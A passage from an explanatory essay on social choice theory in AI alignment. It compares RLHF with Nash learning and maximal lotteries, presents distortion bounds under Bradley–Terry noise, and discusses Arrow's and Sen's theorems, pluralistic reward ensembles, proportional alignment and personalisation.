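As in RLHF, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the initial model. The penalty applies to both players in the game, which then has exactly one equilibrium. In the five-voter example, suppose the initial model produces each response a third of the time and the penalty is 0.05 times the KL divergence. The trained model then produces A 83% of the time, B 15% and C 3%. In the earlier example with a reward model and strong optimisation (β = 10), it produced B 95% of the time.

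Nash learning also depends less on how often developers sample each response. Sampling C less often could make the reward model switch from B to A. Nash learning, however, uses the margin in each contest, and sampling a pair more often only makes the estimate of its margin more precise.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues, who used the five-voter profile to criticise RLHF, recommend Nash learning as a way to approximate maximal lotteries. They report that in experiments it followed majorities and handled cycles more robustly than standard RLHF.

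### Cycles among annotators

When a Condorcet winner exists, Nash learning without a penalty chooses it, as does any other Condorcet-consistent method, so lotteries are useful only when majorities cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a 2025 result by Liu and colleagues that the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of annotators grows.

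If each annotator ranks three responses at random, the chance of a cycle levels off at 8.8% as the number of annotators grows, as calculated earlier. A cycle becomes almost certain only if the number of responses grows too. For example, we can divide 30 responses into ten separate sets of three, which random rankings order independently of one another. With many annotators, the chance that none of the ten sets contains a cycle is 0.912^10, or about 40%. With 300 responses, and therefore 100 sets, the chance that none contains a cycle is about 0.01%.

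Random rankings are a pessimistic assumption, since annotators agree about many responses and their disagreements follow patterns. Even if there is a cycle among 300 responses, it may include only bad responses that a Condorcet winner beats. Such a cycle prevents a reward model from matching every majority, but it does not affect the maximal lottery.

### What comparisons hide

Suppose 60% of people prefer y to z by 0.1 units of utility, and 40% prefer z to y by 0.9. If everyone reports their true preference, y wins by 60 to 40, and RLHF, Copeland and maximal lotteries all choose it. But average welfare is then lower than it would be with z, by 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30. If the majority instead preferred y by 0.9 and the minority preferred z by 0.1, choosing y would raise average welfare by 0.50. A method that uses only the 60–40 split cannot distinguish these cases.

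A method's *distortion* is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means that no welfare is lost. If the 60% value y at 0.01 and z at 0, while the 40% value z at 1 and y at 0, then choosing y gives an average of 0.006 when 0.4 was possible, a ratio of about 67. The ratio grows without limit as the majority's preference gets weaker.

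Theorists usually limit the welfare loss by fixing the scale of each person's utilities, for example by requiring them to add up to 1. Even so, when people always answer according to their ranking, the worst-case loss under any lottery rule grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of alternatives.

### How mistakes reveal intensity

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, obtain much better guarantees by assuming that people sometimes make mistakes. Every utility is between 0 and 1, and each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model, preferring y to z with probability

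σ(η(u(y) − u(z))).

The parameter η measures how closely people's answers follow their utilities. When η is 0, people answer at random, and when it is large, they almost always choose the response they prefer. If someone chooses a response with utility 0 over one with utility 1 only 1% of the time, η is about 4.6.

Mistakes help because people with weak preferences make more of them. In the 60–40 example with η = 4.6, the majority chooses y only 61% of the time, while the minority chooses z 98% of the time. Overall, z wins 63% of comparisons, which is the right result. With η = 20, people make too few mistakes, and y wins 53% of comparisons.

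Some information is still lost because σ is curved. Doubling a small difference in utility almost doubles its effect on the answers, but doubling a large one has much less effect. Gölz and colleagues use this to construct populations that no method can handle. Suppose η is 4.6 and 2.3% of people value response a at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values a at 0 and all other responses at 0.01. The two groups balance, so every comparison comes out 50–50. Response a has an average utility of 0.0229 and the others 0.0098, but nothing in the totals shows which response is a. With many responses, any method will probably pick another one and get 2.34 times less utility than it could have. (The absolute difference is only 0.013, because distortion is a ratio and can be large when little is at stake.)

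For any η, this construction shows that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. Nash learning attains this bound. The proof replaces the curve σ with a linear bound. When η is 4.6, the chance that someone prefers a response they value at u to one they value at v exceeds one half by at most 1.15u − 0.49v. Averaging over people and responses gives the same inequality for the average utilities of two policies. The Nash policy wins at least half of the comparisons against any other policy, including the one with the highest average utility. So 1.15 times the Nash policy's average utility is at least 0.49 times the best possible average, and the ratio between them is at most 1.15/0.49, or about 2.34.

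Bradley–Terry reward learning has a weaker guarantee than Nash learning. Without a KL penalty, it chooses the Borda winner, which may not beat the best response in a direct comparison. The proof compares these two responses through their average scores against all the responses, so it has to use the linear bound twice, and the resulting guarantee is the square of the one for Nash learning. The true worst case lies between order η and order η².

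| η | Chance of choosing a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

These results assume an unlimited number of comparisons by people drawn at random from the model's users. They treat each prompt separately, so they do not cover errors in generalising to new prompts. The RLHF bound also requires developers to draw the two responses in each pair independently from the same distribution.

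The most important assumption is that everyone has the same η and a common scale of utility. In Sen's terms, this makes gains and losses comparable between people. If some annotators make careless mistakes, the method will treat them as having weak preferences.

### Staying close to the initial model

The difference between the two methods can be much larger when the trained model must stay close to the initial one. Nash learning keeps its guarantee, measured against the best policy that stays equally close, but Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η.

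Their example has three responses, a, b and c, and sets η = 10. One person in 5,000 values b at 1 and both a and c at 0, while everyone else values a at 0.1, b at 0 and c at 1. Almost everyone prefers c to both a and b, so a and b rarely beat c, but b does so slightly more often than a because the minority's strong preference for b has more effect than the majority's weak preference for a over b. If c appears 25,000 times as often as a or b in the comparisons, these rare wins determine the fit, and b gets a higher reward than a.

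This does no harm if the model can produce c, which gets the highest reward. But suppose the initial model produces a and b equally often and effectively never produces c. The penalty then keeps the trained model from producing c, so RLHF moves it towards b. The average utility of b is 0.0002, and that of a is about 500 times higher, at about 0.1.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the exponential loss comes from collecting comparisons about responses that the model hardly ever gives. They study a version of RLHF that limits how extreme rewards can be. In a representative case, its distortion is of order ηB, ignoring logarithmic factors, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparisons and in the initial model's output. If the two distributions match, distortion is of order η, which is the best possible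 up to a constant factor.

The case against RLHF is therefore weaker when developers sample the comparisons from the model they are about to train. Reusing old comparisons, or comparing responses from other models, is riskier. Gölz and colleagues also prove that RLHF's distortion has no limit if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. They point out that Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, fits the same kind of scores to users' votes and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

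### Averages and groups

A guarantee about average utility does not protect any particular group of users. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proposes a method that gives different lotteries to users from different, possibly overlapping groups. As the number of comparisons grows, its guarantee for each group approaches the best possible guarantee for the whole population. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the model is allowed to produce it every time, distortion for that group approaches 1.

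They tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using the ratings as utilities and simulating one comparison per person. The simulated choices always favored the coffee the person had rated higher, so η was infinite and the theory gave no guarantee. On average, the worst-served of six groups had a distortion of 1.28 under Nash learning, 1.12 when coffees were chosen at random, and 1.08 under the new method. Compared with random choice, Nash learning raised average welfare for the whole population but lowered it for several groups.

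In a second test, a language model played people with different backgrounds and rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" Worst-group distortion was 1.07 under the new method and 1.36 under Nash learning. It was 1.74 under random choice, partly because two of the answers were wrong. All these ratios are far below the theoretical worst cases, but each test had only a few options. Brodkey and colleagues call both studies exploratory, and their main comparisons do not include RLHF.

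### What richer feedback adds

If each person makes only one comparison, a population that is indifferent between y and z looks the same as one in which half strongly prefer y and half strongly prefer z, because both split 50–50. The difference matters for any goal that depends on how welfare is distributed, such as Nash welfare.

Asking each person to make the same comparison twice can separate the two cases. If indifferent people answer at random each time, their two answers agree half of the time, whereas people with strong preferences nearly always give the same answer. Asking each person to make two different comparisons can also help. In the example where 2.3% of people love response a and every contest is tied, suppose each person judges two contests that involve a. If their mistakes are independent, 25.6% of people choose a both times, compared with 25.0% for any other response tested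 in the same way. With enough people, this difference reveals which response is a.

But the method must keep track of which answers came from the same person. RLHF and Nash learning pool the comparisons, so the lower bound on distortion still applies to them no matter how many comparisons each person makes. Halpern and colleagues describe recent work on linear social choice in which, under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the full distribution of preferences in the population. Developers could then maximise any measure of welfare they chose.

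Another option is to show people three responses and ask for the best. Suppose x and x′ are nearly the same and y is very different. Half of the population prefers both x and x′ to y, the other half prefers y to both, and each half splits evenly on whether x or x′ is better. Every pairwise contest is then a tie, as it would be if people ranked the three at random. But when people choose the best of the three, y gets half of the choices and x and x′ get a quarter each, whereas random rankings would give each response a third. Halpern and colleagues report that, in one model of hidden utilities, answers to best-of-three questions identify almost everything about the population's preferences.

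Response times can indicate how strong a preference is without any extra questions, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. A quick answer can also mean that the responses being compared were short or that the annotator was not paying attention, so developers would have to separate these causes. Comparing preference strength between people is harder, because someone who decides quickly and consistently may care more about the result or may simply be more decisive, and timing alone does not show which.

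## What the impossibility results imply for a single AI model

Developers usually train one model for millions of people, and some researchers have read the impossibility theorems as proof that no such model can serve all of them democratically. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, bases this argument on Arrow's theorem and one Amartya Sen proved in 1970. He argues that even if the annotators perfectly represent a model's users, Arrow's theorem implies that any rule satisfying unanimity, IIA and transitivity lets one annotator decide everything, and Sen's theorem implies that RLHF cannot respect the private preferences of more than one person. He concludes that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible", and recommends that developers align each model with a narrower group and disclose the voting rule they used.

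Others had already applied impossibility theorems to AI. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) describes work by Eckersley that started from theorems in population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes and levels of welfare.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Some choices seem to belong to one person. Sen's example was the colour of your walls. If you prefer pink to white, you should have pink, even if most of the community would rather see white. His condition of *minimal liberalism* requires that at least two people each get their way on at least one pair of alternatives. He proved that no rule can satisfy both this condition and unanimity and still select at least one alternative for every profile of preferences.

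Sen's example involves two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

- Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. His ranking is nobody, Prude, Lewd.
- Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would hate the book to go unread. His ranking is Prude, Lewd, nobody.

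Prude alone decides whether he reads the book or nobody does, and he prefers that nobody read it, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude". Lewd alone decides whether he reads it or nobody does, and he prefers to read it, so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody". But both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so unanimity puts "Prude" above "Lewd". Every alternative now has another above it. The theorem does not assume IIA or a transitive collective ranking, so giving up either one does not resolve the conflict.

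In Mishra's version, annotators A and B compare three statements about a political party: (1) it is fascist, (2) it is not fascist, and (3) its agenda is complicated. A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and B ranks them 2, 3, 1. These rankings don't produce a paradox, because the collective ranking 2, 3, 1 meets every requirement in the example. There would be a paradox if B ranked the statements 1, 2, 3, because the annotators' preferences would then have the same pattern as Prude's and Lewd's. Even then, it is hard to see why either annotator should have a right to choose between two of the statements, since every user would see the result.

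The paradox applies more naturally to a model that can answer each user differently. Suppose it can write an explicit story for Prude, for Lewd or for neither, and their preferences follow the same pattern as before. If each man had his own model, Lewd would get the story, although both would rather it went to Prude. Narrower models are therefore still subject to Sen's theorem, since they protect each user's choices but violate unanimity. This may be the right tradeoff, since the unanimous preference exists only because each man wants to control what the other reads.

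### Which of Arrow's conditions a model must meet

Democratic training is compatible with Arrow's theorem, as standard RLHF shows. Under ideal conditions, RLHF gives the same ranking as the Borda count, which treats annotators equally and violates only one of Arrow's conditions, IIA. The theorem applies to any group of two or more people, so choosing a narrower group helps only if its members agree more.

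Mishra also gives an example in which 30% of annotators rank response x over y over z, 45% rank y over z over x, and 25% rank z over x over y. The majority preferences form a cycle, since x beats y by 55% to 45%, y beats z by 75% to 25%, and z beats x by 70% to 30%. How much of a problem this is depends on the model's task.

A chatbot needs to give only one response, not rank every possible one. But *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that a result similar to Arrow's covers rules that only pick a winner. Whichever of the three responses the model gives, at least 55% of annotators prefer the same alternative. But people may be satisfied with a response that is not their favourite. If all the annotators would accept either of their first two choices, 75% accept y, 70% accept z and 55% accept x.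 Counting acceptances is a form of grading, so Arrow's theorem does not apply, though the method works well only if people have similar standards for what is acceptable.

Arrow's theorem also proves only that a rule fails on some profile, and that profile might never occur. An and Du observe that universal guarantees can rule out methods that perform well on realistic data. They add that such guarantees can be too optimistic, because a method may fail when the data change or people act strategically. Developers of a general-purpose model cannot safely exclude any profile in advance, since users will ask about subjects nobody anticipated.

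IIA is attractive for language models because the "irrelevant" alternatives are whatever responses the developers happened to sample. But IIA also excludes evidence about strength of preference. Independence of clones removes much of the arbitrariness without excluding that evidence. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that rules based on rankings must weaken IIA to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes. This still leaves many rules to choose from.

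A model can also give different answers to the same question. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that fairness may require this for controversial questions, since any single answer leaves out relevant considerations on one side. In Mishra's example, the maximal lottery selects x 50% of the time, y 40% and z 10%. Alternatively, a rule can select several responses, which the model can present as a list.

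### Choosing a rule deliberately

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers already aggregate preferences, usually without saying how, and should use social choice theory to do it openly. In one proposal, a jury ranks several responses to each prompt, a social welfare function chosen by the developers combines the rankings, and the reward model learns from the result. In another, a model uses facts about each person to predict how that person would rate a response. Developers then simulate ratings from a representative population and combine those. Either method would make it easy to disclose the voting rule, as Mishra recommends. Conitzer and colleagues set out a research agenda in the paper and do not test either method.

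In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) consider it naive to conclude from Arrow's theorem that direct public input is untenable, because the desirable axioms depend on the decision. They also point out that the comparison with voting is limited because in RLHF the possible responses are unlimited, each annotator sees only a few, and the reward model must score responses that nobody has judged.

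Some axioms therefore need new definitions that cover unseen responses and people who did not take part. Dai and Fleisig offer such definitions for unanimity, Condorcet consistency and a condition similar to reinforcement. They see no clear equivalent of majority consistency, since the goal is no longer to pick one winner. Their version of Condorcet consistency departs from the original by requiring one response to score higher than another when its average utility is higher by some margin, even if most people prefer the other.

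### Who the voters are

To apply an axiom about voters, someone has to decide who the voters are. In RLHF the voters are annotators, and Mishra reports that about half of OpenAI's were Filipino or Bangladeshi, probably because labour is cheap in those countries. Most of the model's users are not annotators, and the model can also affect people who never use it, such as the target of a fraud it helps to plan.

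Conitzer and colleagues would ideally take into account everyone the system affects. Developers could approximate this with a representative sample, as a citizens' assembly does, or let people elect representatives or delegate their votes. Small children and animals would need someone to speak for them. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) treats representation as a statistical problem, in which a rule's input is some people's views on some issues and its output must reflect the preferences of the whole population.

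Written principles can be voters too, as in Constitutional AI. The case for each axiom depends on which kind of voter we have in mind:

- *Anonymity* is most compelling for users whose interests conflict and who have similar amounts at stake. If annotators are judging a matter of fact, there is a good case for giving more weight to the reliable ones. With principles, nothing requires humour to count as much as honesty.
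- *Non-dictatorship* is a minimal demand among people but not among principles. Developers may want a rule against helping with weapons to override everything else, with the remaining principles deciding only where that rule is indifferent. In Arrow's sense this principle is a dictator, and the arrangement meets all his other conditions.
- *Unanimity* is hard to reject when it reflects what everyone affected wants. Agreement among annotators is weaker evidence, because they may share a bias towards long or flattering answers. Agreement among principles is only as good as the list of principles.
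- *Strategyproofness* matters most for people with a stake in the result. Paid annotators usually have less reason to lie. Principles cannot lie, though the people who write them might word them to favour a particular result.

### Several reward models instead of one

Some methods try to preserve disagreement instead of settling it. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues train an *ensemble*, a set of weighted reward models. The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses y and z, the total weight of the reward models that score y above z equals the share of annotators who prefer y to z. In Mishra's example, three reward models, one for each ranking, with weights of 30%, 45% and 25%, would be perfectly calibrated.

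One reward model per annotator would also achieve this, but a good approximation needs far fewer, however large the population. If we could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen annotators, the expected squared error would be at most 1/(4k), so with 25 reward models the typical error would be at most 10 percentage points.

Developers rarely have enough data to copy individual annotators, so the paper's method adds one reward model at a time, training each to correct the errors of those before it. Halpern and colleagues tested it with Llama 3 8B on four datasets, one of which used scores from other models instead of human judgments. On new prompts, ensembles of two to four reward models had lower calibration errors than any single reward model could achieve if it fully sided with one response in each pair. On a 60–40 split, such a model has a squared error of at least 0.16. This comparison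 somewhat favours the ensemble, because a single Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 60–40 split through a small difference in scores. But strong optimisation would turn that small difference into a near-certain choice.

The paper suggests training a separate policy on each reward model. The system could combine the policies' answers into a list or a consensus statement, pick the policy that best suits the user, or draw one at random according to the weights. Someone must choose among these uses and decide which views to exclude. Halpern and colleagues prove that removing reward models that disagree unusually often with the population reduces calibration by only a limited amount, but this filter cannot distinguish dangerous views from merely unpopular ones.

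Pairwise calibration also leaves some facts about the population unknown. If half the people rank A over B over C and the rest rank C over B over A, every pairwise contest is a tie. The same is true if half rank B over A over C and the rest rank C over A over B. The same ensemble would be calibrated to both populations, even though B is nobody's favourite in the first and the favourite of half the people in the second.

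### Probabilities in proportion to support

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim for *proportional alignment*, which requires a response's probability to be at least a certain fraction of the share of people who rank it first. Their rule gives each response a probability proportional to its lowest support in any pairwise contest. This lowest support is at least as large as the response's share of first places, because anyone who ranks it first supports it in every contest.

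In Mishra's example the lowest figures are 30%, 45% and 25%, which equal the shares of first places. When every contest among A, B and C is a tie, the lowest figures are all 50%, so each response gets a probability of one third. A response that half the population ranks first then gets two thirds of its proportional share. Kim and colleagues prove that no method that uses only pairwise shares can guarantee more than two thirds of the proportional share for three responses, or more than 2/M of it for M responses.

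The axiom depends only on first choices, but the rule uses more information. In the earlier example of 100 voters with different favourites and a shared second choice, the rule selects the second choice almost half the time, because 99% of voters prefer it to any given favourite. However, adding a near-copy of one option can change the probability of selecting another. If 60% of voters prefer x to y, the rule selects y with probability 40%, but adding a rewording of x that ties with x reduces this to 29%.

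Proportional alignment conflicts with Condorcet consistency, because a Condorcet-consistent rule would give y no chance. Kim and colleagues include a parameter that gradually moves their rule towards a Condorcet-consistent one. They tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. People preferred RLHF's choice to a random film 78% of the time, but RLHF gave some people's favourites no chance of selection. People preferred the fully proportional rule's choice to a random film only 60% of the time, but that rule gave every film at least 49% of its proportional share on average.

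The benefit was less consistent when they fine-tuned a small language model on preferences generated by GPT-4.1. When groups wanted different styles, the worst-represented group got 50% of its proportional share, up from 38% under a standard training method. When groups wanted different levels of expertise, that figure rose only from 13% to 14%.

Developers still have to choose how much to favour the majority and which responses are eligible. If 5% of users ranked instructions for a crime first, strict proportionality would require the model to give those instructions 5% of the time.

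### Personalisation

Personalisation gives each user or group of users a different model or different answers. One approach learns a summary of each user's preferences from their feedback, and another adjusts a small part of the model for each user. Halpern and colleagues caution that these methods may need strong assumptions and could create echo chambers. Telling a single model to adopt a particular point of view is simpler, but Halpern and colleagues cite evidence that the results are often inconsistent or stereotyped.

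Even dividing users into broad groups can help, as it did in the coffee test by Brodkey and colleagues. But coffee is an easy case, because one person's choice hardly affects anyone else. Dai and Fleisig distinguish preferences that developers can personalise from judgments that must apply to all users. How to explain a maths problem may be a matter of personal preference, while how to discuss a conspiracy theory may need a judgment that applies to everyone. Users cannot each decide where this distinction lies, so a personalised system still needs a collective decision about what can be personalised. Conitzer and colleagues add that separate systems could divide people unnecessarily or conflict with one another, and that some institutions, such as a national government, may need a single system for everyone.

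### Whether preferences are the right input

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to aggregating preferences at all. It argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a choice between two responses does not record those reasons. Some values may also be impossible to measure on a common scale, so a person may have no complete ranking to report. Training also often treats an answer to a narrow question as an overall preference, but an annotator who says that one response is less harmful may still prefer the other.

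"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in a system negotiate and agree on its standards. Different systems would then follow different standards.

A defender of aggregation can accept much of this. Social choice theory also covers grades, approvals and judgments about whether propositions are true, so it does not require treating every answer as an overall preference. But people will disagree about standards as well as responses. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution for an AI system is itself the product of aggregation, and that someone must still use discretion when its principles conflict.

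Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that agreement differs from aggregation because people can change their minds as they hear each other's reasons, and may accept a common standard even if they would rank particular responses differently. This is plausible for many standards. Where people still disagree, requiring everyone's agreement gives each person a veto, so the developer's existing standard stays in force.
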